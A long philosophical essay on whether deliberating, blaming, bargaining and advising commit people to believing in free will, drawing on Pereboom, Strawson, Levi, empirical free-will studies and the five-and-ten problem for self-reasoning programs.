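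Kapitan defends this with two logical distinctions. A determinist believes that something fixes which flavour she will choose, but she needn't believe of any particular flavour that something fixes her choosing it. Similarly, someone who knows that last night's lottery had a winner but hasn't seen the numbers believes that some ticket won, without believing it of any particular ticket.

The other distinction is between lacking a belief and believing the opposite. Nadia can deliberate about whether to choose vanilla only if she doesn't believe that something already makes her choose it. It doesn't follow that she must believe that nothing does. Kapitan suspects that (c) looks obvious partly because people confuse these two requirements.

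### Pereboom's two conditions

Derk Pereboom developed this approach in 2014, and *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) defends his version. Pereboom sets two conditions for deliberating rationally between soup and fish. First, the woman can't be certain that she will order the soup or certain that she won't, and the same goes for the fish. Nor can she believe that ordering either would conflict with anything she treats as settled while she decides. Second, she must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge the soup best, under normal conditions she would order it on the basis of that judgment, and likewise for the fish.

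The man in the room meets the first condition, since he is not certain which door he will leave by. He fails the second because he knows there is one door he would not get through even if he judged it best. The determinist meets both. She believes that she would order the soup if she judged it best and the fish if she judged that best. She can consistently also believe that the past allows only one of these judgements, just as it can be true that a kettle would boil if somebody switched it on, even though nobody ever will.

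Dana Nelkin's version of the second condition is that a rational deliberator must believe her deliberation will explain why she does one thing rather than another. The woman's thinking can explain why she has fish rather than soup, but the man's thinking can't explain why he leaves by the left door rather than the right, because a lock explains that.

Nelkin's view is less helpful to someone who is also a free-will sceptic because, as Chevarie-Cossette notes, Nelkin thinks rational deliberators are committed to seeing themselves as accountable for what they do. Caruso, himself a free-will sceptic, thinks deliberation requires only that a person's action result from her own decision, and that deserving blame requires much more.

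Caruso also offers a very short proof that determinists can deliberate rationally. One morning he considered the weather and whom he might meet, and chose his clothes accordingly, while believing in determinism throughout. A critic might say that he only thought he believed in determinism. Caruso answers that this assumes what the critic has to prove, and that believing that one believes something seems to be enough for believing it. The second answer needs more argument, because Juliet, the professor who defends racial equality but marks down her black students, may be wrong about what she fully believes. But Juliet's marks differ from those a consistent believer in equality would give, whereas Caruso does nothing that a consistent determinist wouldn't do, unless we already accept that deliberation requires (c).

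### Levy's demand, and a more obliging room

Neil Levy thinks that anyone who defends the deliberating determinist must show both that her beliefs are consistent and that believing in determinism doesn't put her under great psychological strain. Her beliefs might be consistent even if she could choose lunch only by forcing determinism out of her mind. By Schwitzgebel's standard, she might then be only partway to believing in determinism.

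Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, retell a case in which Levy thinks a determinist deliberates. Sally is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. She also knows that an alien scientist who can predict human decisions perfectly has predicted which door she will choose, and that this door is the unlocked one. Levy says that Sally can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on her deliberation. She believes (b) but not (c), a combination missing from the cases of the man and the soldier. If Levy is right about her, the man's difficulty was not simply that one of his doors was locked.

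Pećnjak and Anić deny that Sally deliberates. They say she may as well grab either handle without thinking, because the door she grabs will be the unlocked one. That is true if she doesn't care which door she uses. But if one led to a garden and the other to a motorway, she would have a good reason to think first, because the motorway would be dangerous whatever the scientist had predicted.

They also object more generally that in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature produce every thought, so nobody controls her own thinking and nobody really deliberates. On this view, deliberation requires determinism to be false, whatever the deliberator believes. They accept that a determinist could deliberate in a world without determinism, though her belief in determinism would be false. This doesn't help the woman's companion, because he can't tell whether determinism is true by watching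 her frown at a menu.

Levy, in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, rejects van Inwagen's first step, the claim that people can deliberate about an act only if they believe it is possible for them. Two examples support him. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is choosing between two streets on his way to work. James has no belief about whether either street is open, but assumes for the purpose of choosing that both are. Karen Nielsen imagines being trapped in a canyon with her hand under a boulder. She would doubt that she had the courage to cut the hand off, but given the alternative it would be irrational not to consider it.

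### Deciding to do what may be impossible

Chevarie-Cossette agrees that deliberators needn't believe they have alternatives, but he argues that they must not believe they lack them. His argument concerns the decision at the end of deliberation. It would be absurd to decide "I shall swim this afternoon, though I can't", because decisions help people to plan, and nobody can plan around something impossible. He thinks it is almost as bad to decide on an option when one believes that either that option or its only alternative is impossible.

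His example is Skye, who is choosing between a run and a swim but believes that she never has real alternatives. She thinks that one of them is impossible for her, but doesn't know which. When she decides to run, she has not yet concluded that she will, so she has no grounds for thinking that she can. For a moment, she has decided on something that may be impossible by her own account. The problem can last longer if she promises to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't, because she then also has to suspect that she can't.

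Skye could answer that "can't" means different things in the two cases. If the pool is shut, she will fail to swim even if she decides to. If only determinism rules out the swim, it does so through her decision to run, so she doesn't have to plan around it. Chevarie-Cossette objects that it is ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for responsibility. But planning an afternoon and judging whether someone deserves blame are different tasks, and it would not be surprising if they required different senses.

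If Chevarie-Cossette is right, Skye is slightly irrational when she decides, but it doesn't follow that she secretly believes she has alternatives. He thinks people like her do deliberate, and that it would be irrational for them to stop. To infer a hidden belief from her decision, an observer would have to assume that she is never irrational, even for a moment.

### The woman with the two buttons

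Yishai Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about acceptance) offers a different counterexample in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*. Betty can press a button on the left that gives her $1,000 or a button on the right that gives $1,000 to Oxfam. She has debts, but she thinks the money would help other people more. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will use radio signals to make her briefly more or less selfish, so that she presses that button. She doesn't know which button it is.

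Cohen argues that Betty meets Pereboom's two conditions but can't deliberate rationally. He relies on a principle about influence. Suppose a person believes that someone else is about to do one of two things, that one guarantees an event and the other prevents it, and that she can't affect which he does. According to Cohen, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, Alex, who is watching a billiards match on television, can't deliberate about whether to let the player pocket a particular ball, because he has no influence on the shot.

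Cohen then makes the interference less direct in each case. In the second case, Betty believes that the scientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training practices determine her choice, and in the fourth, that the past and the laws of nature do. Cohen finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that if Betty can't deliberate in the first case, an ordinary determinist can't either. Pereboom had used a similar series of four cases to argue that nobody is morally responsible if determinism is true.

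Caruso replies that Betty differs from Alex because she presses a button as a result of her own decision, whereas nothing Alex thinks or decides affects the shot. Caruso also takes the cases in reverse order. He says that an ordinary determinist can deliberate and that, since nothing relevant changes between the cases, Betty can deliberate in all of them. Cohen had considered exempting a person's own decisions from his principle but thought this ad hoc. The exemption is natural, though, since people deliberate in order to make decisions.

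Another possible answer allows that Betty can't deliberate in the first case. According to Cohen, the scientists do not alter her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. But if they make her more selfish, she will press the left button even if she judges that she has most reason to press the right one. Betty therefore believes that her judgement will make no difference. She meets Pereboom's second condition only because it concerns normal conditions, and hers are not normal. In her actual situation she seems to lack (b), as the man in the room does. Cohen takes Nelkin to hold a view of this kind. An ordinary determinist, by contrast, believes that her judgement usually affects what she does.

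Cohen could reply that people often deliberate while knowing that they may act against their better judgement. In his example, Brian is supervising a children's party and wondering whether to help a friend move furniture that evening. Brian knows that by then he may be too selfish to do what he thinks best. But he believes that his judgement might affect what he does, whereas Betty doesn't believe this about her own judgement if she understands what the scientists are doing.

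### Does denying free choice defeat itself?

Some philosophers look for the contradiction in the act of arguing for determinism. *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1972) begins with James Jordan's version. He argued that if determinism is true, earlier causes make some people believe it and others reject it, and these causes have no assured connection with whether it is true, so nobody could know that it was.

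Boyle and colleagues think this argument fails because Jordan assumes that evidence can't be among the causes of a belief. Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out that a determinist's awareness of the evidence may be exactly what causes her belief. A. J. Ayer had used the example of a calculating machine, which works by physical causes and also follows the laws of logic.

Their own argument is about what people commit themselves to when they assert something. They model it on the claim that every attempt to generalise without restriction is meaningless. This claim is its own counterexample, because it is an unrestricted generalisation that people can understand. In outline, they argue that someone who says people ought to accept determinism is appealing to a standard of good reasoning, and that people ought to follow such a standard only if they are free to follow it or not. So a determinist who argues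 for her view relies on the freedom that she denies.

The argument depends on this link between "ought" and free choice, which is doubtful for beliefs. A woman looking straight at a mug ought to believe that it is there, but she can't choose to believe otherwise. A determinist who argues with people has to expect that good reasons can change their minds, but she can expect this even if she thinks their minds are determined. In any case, the argument applies to her only while she is defending determinism.

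### Two people with the same menu

Suppose a determinist and a believer in undetermined choice are ordering from the same menu. Each values good fish at 10, good soup at 7 and a bad dish of either kind at 0. Each thinks the fish will be good with probability 0.8 and the soup with probability 0.9. For both of them, the expected value of the fish is 8 and that of the soup is 6.3, so both order the fish. If the waiter says the fish is yesterday's, they may both switch to soup.

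This calculation depends on how good each dish is likely to be if they order it and how much they would enjoy it, not on belief (c). A longer menu or different prices would not make their choices differ either. By Weatherson's test, (c) is as irrelevant to their choice as whether Caesar had breakfast before crossing the Rubicon, because supposing it true or false would not change what they prefer to eat.

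What the companion sees therefore tells him almost nothing about (c). Suppose his credence that the woman believes (c) is 0.3 before she opens the menu, and that 99 percent of diners hesitate over a menu whether they believe (c) or not. After watching her hesitate, his credence should be

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.3.

It would rise to 1 only if he assumed that nobody can hesitate in this way without believing (c), which is what he was trying to establish.

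An experiment that changed what diners believed would be more informative. If the waiter said that the kitchen would send fish whatever they ordered, most would probably stop reading the menu, which would suggest that they had been reading it because they believed (b). Suppose a scientist instead convinced them that the past had already fixed their orders. If they kept reading as carefully as before, that would be evidence that their reading didn't depend on (c). A defender of van Inwagen could say that they still believed (c) too, so their beliefs were now inconsistent. But if he would say this however they behaved, he couldn't cite their behaviour as support. If they put down their menus and waited, like Searle's diner, that would support his view a little, although they might only have confused determinism with fatalism and stopped believing (b).

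The two diners would bet differently on determinism itself. Suppose an infallible physicist will announce tomorrow whether determinism is true, and a ticket pays £1 if it is. The determinist might pay 90p for the ticket and the other diner only 10p. If the woman who ordered the fish paid 90p, this would be evidence against her companion's claim that she believes (c). No such physicist exists, so nobody could settle the bet. The diners might also disagree about whether to blame a clumsy waiter, or whether anyone could predict their orders, but they can choose a dish without considering these further questions about freedom.

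The woman's hesitation over the menu is good evidence that she believes (a) and (b), since she reads it as though she hasn't decided and as though reading it will affect what she eats. Her companion would learn more about whether she believes (c) by asking her.

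## Does blaming or bargaining with others show a belief that they are free?

After the fish, the waiter spills wine on the woman's coat and she snaps at him. Her companion now has a stronger argument that she believes in free will. Ordering the fish was consistent with any view about freedom, but free-will sceptics deny that anyone deserves blame, and she seems to be blaming the waiter.

Michael Egnor, an American neurosurgeon, turns blame into a general test of belief in free will in Mind Matters' *My Reply to Free Will Deniers*. To find out what a free-will denier really believes, he writes, "steal his laptop or dent his fender" and see whether he holds you morally accountable. Egnor holds that belief is behaviour, which is a blunt form of the dispositional claim. He thinks someone who really denied free will would no more blame a careless driver than they would blame the car. Because he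 thinks nobody lives like that, he concludes that nobody really denies free will, and that people who say they do are showing which side they are on, as they might with a political sign in the garden.

Egnor also says that serial adulterers believe in adultery, since otherwise they wouldn't commit it. But many adulterers think adultery is wrong and do it anyway, and a free-will sceptic could likewise feel resentment while disapproving of it.

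The test also combines several responses that the owner of a dented car might have. He might get angry, ask the driver to pay for the repair, or tell her that she should have looked behind her. He might also think that she deserves to suffer for what she did, even if that would help nobody. A free-will sceptic has to reject only this last belief.

In *Are you skeptical about free will?*, Rabinowitz, himself a sceptic, sees no necessary connection between any behaviour and believing or not believing in free will. Other philosophers who insist that he still believes in it remind him of theists who tell him that deep down he believes in God. He admits that he can't prove his sincerity either, because introspection is unreliable and his story of becoming humbler and more compassionate could be a performance. Jerry Coyne, a biologist whom Egnor criticises, describes similar benefits in *A meta-analysis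 of many studies shows no long-term consequences* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), where he counts greater empathy and a weaker wish for retribution among the healthy effects of his outlook. If he is right, an observer should look at how much sceptics blame people and in what way, since a single angry outburst would reveal little.

### Strawson on resentment

The philosopher P. F. Strawson also started from everyday blame but drew a different conclusion. His "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) discusses what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and forgiveness, which people have in response to the good will, ill will or indifference of others. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a bus passenger who gets angry when a man steps on her toe. If she then learns that the bus lurched and threw him off balance, she will have little to resent,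 even though her toe hurts just as much.

In that case she excuses the man because he showed her no ill will. In other cases people stop resenting someone because of who he is, such as a small child or someone severely deranged. Strawson said we then take an "objective attitude" and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. He thought we can fight or even negotiate with such a person, but can't really quarrel or reason with him.

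Strawson thought determinism would give us no reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. A driver who despises other people still despises them if her contempt has causes, and determinism doesn't imply that all adults are deranged. He accepted that we can be detached about a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved. But he didn't think we could be detached about everybody all the time, since we would have to give up friendship, love and gratitude as we know them. Even if we could choose to live like that, he thought it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain or lose, and that the truth of determinism would not settle the question.

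Strawson (2003), a reprint of the essay, therefore treats our commitment to these attitudes as independent of any theory about whether everything has a cause. He did not conclude that people who feel resentment hold a theory of freedom. If he is right, the woman's sharp words show that she expected the waiter to take care and thought he hadn't, but not that she thinks the spill was undetermined beforehand.

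Philosophers disagree about how P. F. Strawson's argument works. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* notes that many readers take him to say simply that people cannot give up attitudes such as resentment. That would be a weak defence, because a man who can't stop fearing house spiders may still be wrong about the danger. Others take him to say that nobody can question a whole practice using ideas, such as responsibility, that belong to it. She thinks neither reading prepares one for the central passage.

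A sceptic can object to Strawson's account of exemptions. We excuse a small child because she lacks some ability that adults have, not because children are unusual, and determinism might show that adults lack an ability that deserving blame requires. To be convincing, the sceptic must identify that ability and show why blame depends on it. McGeer (2014) finds three strands in Strawson's defence: his trust in natural human attitudes, his emphasis on everyday practice, and an appeal to the consequences of holding people responsible. Sceptics can accept the appeal to consequences, since a practice can have good effects even if nobody deserves anything.

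### Blame without desert

Derk Pereboom thinks that sceptics about free will can give up the idea that people deserve praise or blame and still keep much of what Strawson valued. He treats blame as moral protest, so the car's owner can tell the driver that she acted badly and ask her to pay, hoping that she will take more care and that they can part on good terms. The driver can feel sorry and resolve to do better without thinking that she deserves to feel bad. Among friends, sadness and disappointment could often replace resentment.

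Pereboom and Gregg Caruso compare confining dangerous offenders to quarantine. A health authority may confine a woman with a dangerous infection to protect other people, though nobody thinks she deserves it. They argue that a state could confine violent people for the same reason, as long as it imposed no more hardship than safety required and tried to deal with the causes of crime. *The Big Minority View* considers this model as a remedy for cruelty in criminal justice. It says the present system rests on the popular idea that, with rare exceptions, people can choose to behave in many different ways.

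Saul Smilansky agrees with the sceptics that people lack the freedom that desert is usually thought to require, but he opposes the quarantine model. If offenders don't deserve hardship, he argues, the state must compensate them for confinement, and prisons would have to be so pleasant that they deterred nobody. A defender of the model could answer that patients in quarantine are owed decent conditions, which cost much less than luxury.

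Smilansky also thinks it is fortunate that most people falsely believe in free will, because the belief supports their sense of responsibility, their self-respect and their refusal to punish the innocent. If so, Egnor may be right that people who blame others believe in freedom, but their belief would not be evidence that anyone is free.

### Bargaining, promising and advising

Suppose the owner of the dented car asks the driver for money. He thinks the probability that she will pay £300 if he asks for it is 0.5, and the probability that she will pay £200 if he asks for that is 0.9. He can expect £150 from the higher demand and £180 from the lower one, so he asks for £200. He needs some idea of how her answer depends on what he asks for, but he doesn't need to believe that her answer is still undetermined.

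He also gives her reasons. If he says the garage wants £250 for a new panel, he expects her to understand this and take it into account, which he wouldn't expect of a vending machine that had kept his change. So bargaining seems to require a belief that the other person can respond to reasons, but it need not involve much respect. Strawson allowed that people can negotiate from the objective attitude, as a police negotiator might offer a hostage-taker food while choosing every word to manage him.

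Advice depends on a similar belief. A doctor tells a patient to stop smoking because she thinks her advice might affect what he does. She can believe this even if she is a determinist, because her advice could be one of the causes that make him stop, and only a fatalist would have to think the advice pointless.

When the driver promises to send the money on Friday, she also gives the owner a right to complain if it doesn't arrive. To rely on her promise, he only needs to think that giving her word makes her more likely to pay. If she breaks it, he may protest and refuse to trust her again. He can do all this, and make promises himself, without thinking that she deserves to suffer for breaking her word.

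In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), the philosopher Christian List says that people have free will if they act on intentions, have more than one option and control which option they take. Psychologists and economists explain human behaviour by describing people in this way, and he argues that physics can't replace these explanations. He thinks we have good reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without, so we should accept that people really choose between options.

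Determinism seems to leave each person only one option. List replies that a description of someone's beliefs and wants leaves out most of the physical detail. Suppose two slightly different arrangements of molecules in the driver's brain would give her exactly the same beliefs and wants, but one would lead her to pay and the other to refuse. Each arrangement allows only one outcome, while her beliefs and wants allow both. List says that she can do either, because choices belong to the psychological level of description.

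A sceptic may reply that a rough description of a coin toss is also compatible with both heads and tails, even if the exact physics permits only one of them. List can answer that a coin isn't free because it has no intentions. But the sceptic's complaint is that the driver didn't choose the arrangement of molecules in her brain, and leaving it out of the description doesn't explain why she would deserve to suffer for what it led her to do. List's argument may show that she has a kind of freedom, but a sceptic such as Pereboom can accept that kind. The argument is also about whether the driver is free, not what the owner believes, so it can't show that he believes in anything more than her ability to respond to reasons.

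### When people read that free will is an illusion

If blame and good behaviour depend on a belief in freedom, weakening that belief should change them. Smilansky would expect people to behave worse, and Pereboom and Caruso would expect them to be less vengeful. Psychologists have tried to test this by giving people arguments against free will.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Vohs and Schooler gave some participants a text that presented behaviour as the result of genes and environment, and others a neutral text. Everyone then did arithmetic problems on a computer with a supposed fault that would reveal the answers unless they prevented it. People who had read the deterministic text let the answers appear more often. In a second experiment, participants read a series of statements and later paid themselves for the problems they had solved. Those who had read statements against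 free will took suspiciously large amounts.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large project to repeat psychology experiments, found no significant effect on cheating. Neither did Monroe and colleagues in 2017, nor Nadelhoffer and colleagues in two experiments published in 2020.

In 2011, Davide Rigoni and colleagues tested whether weakening people's belief in free will affects their brain activity. They divided 30 people aged 18 to 24 into two groups and told one group that scientists had discovered free will to be an illusion (Association for Psychological Science, *Does Belief in Free Will Lead to Action?*). The participants then pressed a button whenever they liked and reported when they had first been aware of intending to press it, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The readiness potential is a gradual change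 in the brain's electrical activity before a voluntary movement. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Debunking people's belief in free will takes the intention out*, its early part, from about 1.3 to 0.4 seconds before the movement, was weaker in the people who had read that free will is an illusion.

Rigoni and colleagues suggested that these people put less intention into the movement, but said it was an open question how this might happen. Each group had only about 15 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it. In a later experiment, described in *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement* (2013), Lynn, Van Dessel and Brass applied painful heat to participants' wrists. They reported that people who had read statements against free will were slower to stop the pain when the choice was theirs. Of the 48 people who finished, 26 said enduring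 the heat had taken no effort, and the main analysis covered only 25 people.

In a 2014 experiment by Azim Shariff and colleagues, participants read about a man who had beaten another man to death and recommended a prison sentence. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* reports that those who had first read a text rejecting free will recommended a sentence half as long, on average, as the others did. In another experiment, students recommended shorter sentences after a term of neuroscience than before it, while a term of geography made no difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Minimizing Belief in Free Will May Lessen Support for Criminal Punishment* says that people who had learned about the brain seemed to recommend less punishment because they thought the criminal less blameworthy. But Monroe and colleagues found no effect on blame or punishment.

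Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues, in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment* (2021), repeated the method with 87 German judges. Some read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and the others read a passage by him that didn't mention it. All then recommended sentences for ten crimes. The judges who had read the argument scored lower on a scale of belief in free will, at 4.48 compared with 4.86. Their sentences averaged 110 months, compared with 115 for the other judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

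The title slightly overstates the results. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of plausible effects, from sentences about 12 months longer to about 22 months shorter. Genschow and colleagues also compared how well the results fitted no effect and some effect, and found only weak support for no effect. They suggest that training and past sentencing decisions guide judges more than reading a page of Crick can. This is plausible, although the judges averaged under three years' experience in criminal law and more than 16 in private law.

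*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), a larger analysis, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who had helped to start this line of research, co-wrote it. The texts and videos lowered stated belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average participant would then believe in free will about as much as the 39th of 100 people in the comparison group, ranked from weakest belief to strongest. The change was smaller when researchers measured it at the end of the experiment, so it may fade within the hour.

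The effects on behaviour were less convincing. Antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 standard deviations overall, but mostly in small experiments, which tend to exaggerate effects because researchers often publish them only when they find something. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to zero. The effects on cheating and punishment weren't significant even before the correction. The meta-analysis therefore found too little evidence that these texts change behaviour, but it couldn't rule out an effect.

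Research published since then seems to support that caution. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, surveyed 8,917 people about ten minor wrongs. One is almost Egnor's test: a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. People who believed more strongly in free will thought that wrongdoers deserved slightly more punishment. Someone whose belief was one standard deviation above their country's average gave ratings 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The importance of religion to a person predicted a larger difference, of 0.18 points. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (2026), a survey in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, also found that belief in free will predicted harsher sentences but explained little of the variation in them.

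If the whole difference of 0.11 points is an effect of belief in free will, a text that lowers the belief by 0.29 standard deviations should lower the ratings by about 0.03 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small, researchers would need nearly 20,000 people in each group, but experiments in the meta-analysis had fewer than 100 per group on average. The lack of a visible change in conduct is therefore weak evidence that blame doesn't depend on the belief. The survey can't show that blame does depend on the belief, because people who want to punish may be more willing to say that wrongdoers act freely.

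Aaron Walton and Brock Bastian have also studied forgiveness experimentally. In one experiment, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone, and in the other, 262 wrote about a time someone had hurt them. Rationale Magazine's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026) reports that people who read arguments against free will were more forgiving of themselves in the first experiment and of the other person in the second, where they also felt less hatred. They still said the person who caused the hurt was responsible and at fault.

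This is roughly what Pereboom would hope for, less hatred with no loss of accountability. However, the comparison groups read arguments for free will, which may have made them less forgiving. The results also rely on how people said they felt shortly after reading, and other researchers have not yet replicated them.

### A deeper belief, a habit or anger?

If a sceptic reads Crick, says that nobody is free and still blames the driver as much as before, he may have a deeper belief in freedom that the text didn't change. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (2023) questions whether a short text can change a belief built up over a lifetime, and raises the possibility that participants just give the answers they think researchers want. Its two studies, with 599 people in total, used experience instead of argument. Some participants drove a car through a game in which invisible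 walls or useless controls determined which way they went. They felt less in control and less responsible, but in the second study their general belief in free will did not change.

Blame could also persist out of habit, as it might for a judge who always gives the usual sentence for a crime. Or the owner may be angry, much as the visitor to the glass walkway is afraid even though she believes she is safe. Blame may also depend, as Strawson held, on a belief about the driver's attitude to other people and not on any belief about determinism.

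These explanations predict different reactions to new information. If the owner learns that the driver had a seizure at the wheel and immediately stops blaming her, his blame wasn't just a habit, and probably depended on what he thought about her control or her attitude. If he instead learns that the past and the laws of nature determined that she would drive carelessly, accepts this, and blames her as before, Strawson's explanation becomes more likely. Someone who thinks his blame shows the deeper belief could reply that he hadn't really taken the information in. An observer could check by asking him how he would bet on whether determinism is true.

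Anger usually fades, so if the owner calmly says a month later that the driver deserves to suffer, he probably believes it. An experimenter could also test for this belief by offering him a chance to make her suffer when it would do no good. Suppose the driver has paid for the repair and will never drive again, and for £20 the owner can secretly give her a miserable day. Her misery would protect nobody, and she would learn nothing from it because she would never know the reason for it. If he refuses, his earlier anger and his demand for money were no sign that he thought she deserved to suffer. If he pays, he may think she deserves it, or he may be spiteful, so the experimenter should also offer him the chance to do the same to a stranger who has done him no harm.

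Some results suggest that belief in freedom is linked in particular to beliefs about what people deserve. Walton and colleagues cite experiments in which weakening belief in free will reduced support for making wrongdoers suffer for its own sake, but not necessarily support for punishment as a deterrent. These experiments include Shariff's, so the same caution applies.

If an owner calmly paid the £20 for the driver but not for the stranger, his choice would be hard to reconcile with free-will scepticism. But he might be a determinist without being a sceptic, since many determinists think people can deserve blame for choices that the past has fixed. His payment would then be consistent with his stated beliefs.

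## What must an agent, human or machine, leave open about its own choice?

A woman who hasn't decided between the fish and the soup may still have a good idea of what she will order. If she had fish on nine of her last ten visits, her companion might put the probability of fish at 0.9, and it seems she could do the same. But some philosophers think that while she is deciding, she cannot have, or at least has no use for, any credence about which dish she will choose.

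Part of their case is that the betting method goes wrong when people bet on their own acts. Suppose a commuter can take the bus, which is worth £10 to her, or the train, which is worth £6. To measure her credence that she will take the train, an observer offers her a ticket that pays if she does. The ticket itself gives her a reason to take the train. If it costs £10 and pays £15, she can gain £5 by buying it and taking the train. That makes the train worth £11 to her, so she should buy the ticket. If it costs £4 and pays £6, she can gain only £2. That makes the train worth £8, so she should refuse the ticket and take the bus. Both tickets cost two thirds of their prize, so if they were bets on rain, which she can't affect, she would buy both or neither.

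The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent therefore has no credences about the options she is choosing between. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the commuter is certain she will take the train once she has bought the £10 ticket. If she doubts it, she may not want to risk the £10. But if she is certain that she always does what is best for her, and can work out what that is, she can already predict her choice.

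Spohn's argument doesn't need that certainty. Even if the offer of a ticket only makes the commuter think she is more likely to take the train, it changes the credence the observer wanted to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes only that bets are a poor way to measure such credences. A ticket for next Tuesday's train would have the same effect, and few people would infer that she can't predict what she will do next Tuesday.

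He also describes a bet that would not influence her. As in the cake-cutting rule, she agrees to a price before learning whether she must buy the ticket or sell it, so the only safe price is the one that matches her credence. But if she has any hint about whether she will buy or sell, she again has a reason to take or avoid the train.

### Levi's four options

Isaac Levi reached Spohn's conclusion with a different argument. Suppose the commuter can pay £5 for a ticket that returns £5 if she takes the bus. She also chooses whether to take the bus, so she has four options.

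| | Buys the ticket | Refuses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bus | £10 | £10 |
| Takes the train | £1 | £6 |

She loses nothing by buying the ticket and taking the bus, so she should be willing to pay the full value of the prize. Only someone certain of winning would pay that much, so the betting method assigns her a credence of 1 that she will take the bus. Levi also holds that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't take it. The bus would then be her only option, and the advice to choose the best option would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has credences about her options while she deliberates.

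Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not make someone willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. The commuter should likewise refuse to pay £5 for the ticket if she might still take the train.

Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that there is no room for such doubt, because taking the bus with the ticket is something she can choose. If she wonders whether she will take the bus, she is predicting and has stopped deliberating. He adds that he never meant that credences about one's own options are incoherent, only that they are useless for deliberation, because they don't help to work out what an option is worth. The value of the bus to her depends on how likely it is to be late, but not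 on how likely she is to take it.

Rabinowicz suggests that credences about one's own choices can save time, since a commuter need not think hard about a route she is almost certain she will reject. They also help to explain some cases of indecision. In a well-known puzzle, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and he believes that Death will be waiting in whichever city he has been reliably predicted to choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there and begins to prefer Damascus, until the same reasoning sends him back towards Aleppo. It is hard to describe his indecision without giving him credences about where he will go.

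In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the arguments of Spohn, Levi and others, and suggests many more theoretical uses for these credences. He also warns that if deliberation removed them, people would constantly have gaps in their credences, which would threaten basic rules of probability. For example, to find the commuter's credence that she will be late if she takes the train, the usual formula divides her credence in "train and late" by her credence in "train". If she has no credence in "train", the formula gives no answer. Rabinowicz thinks the damage would be limited, because the commuter could be confident that the train would make her late without having any credence about taking it.

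Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the disputed view as a claim about what it is rational to consider when deciding. On this version, a man who has broken ten diets may be right to think he will break the eleventh, but he shouldn't treat that prediction as a reason to order cake.

The woman in the restaurant can have a credence of 0.9 that she will have the fish and still have a decision to make, but it seems she can't if she is certain, as Pereboom's first condition implies. The soup has to be epistemically open to her, but none of these philosophers' arguments requires her to hold belief (c), that nothing already settles her order.

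### A program that takes five dollars instead of ten

A program can also choose badly because it can prove too much about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that values only money and can take either $5 or $10. The agent is a program that can read its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

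One would expect there to be no such proof. In fact, if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

Two facts about logic explain this. First, in formal logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true. Second, by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

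Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent will then take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of P is true. It won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The agent's own formal system can prove this.
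5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P looks false but is true, because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved P. More thinking won't help, since the proof contains no mistake, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen if it did.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs would take the $10 in this world. But if the world's code were more complicated, with the same payouts, the shortest proof could again be the misleading one.

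People seem to avoid this trap. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This odd prediction does no harm because it is about the option she should reject anyway, whereas the program's odd prediction is about the better option.

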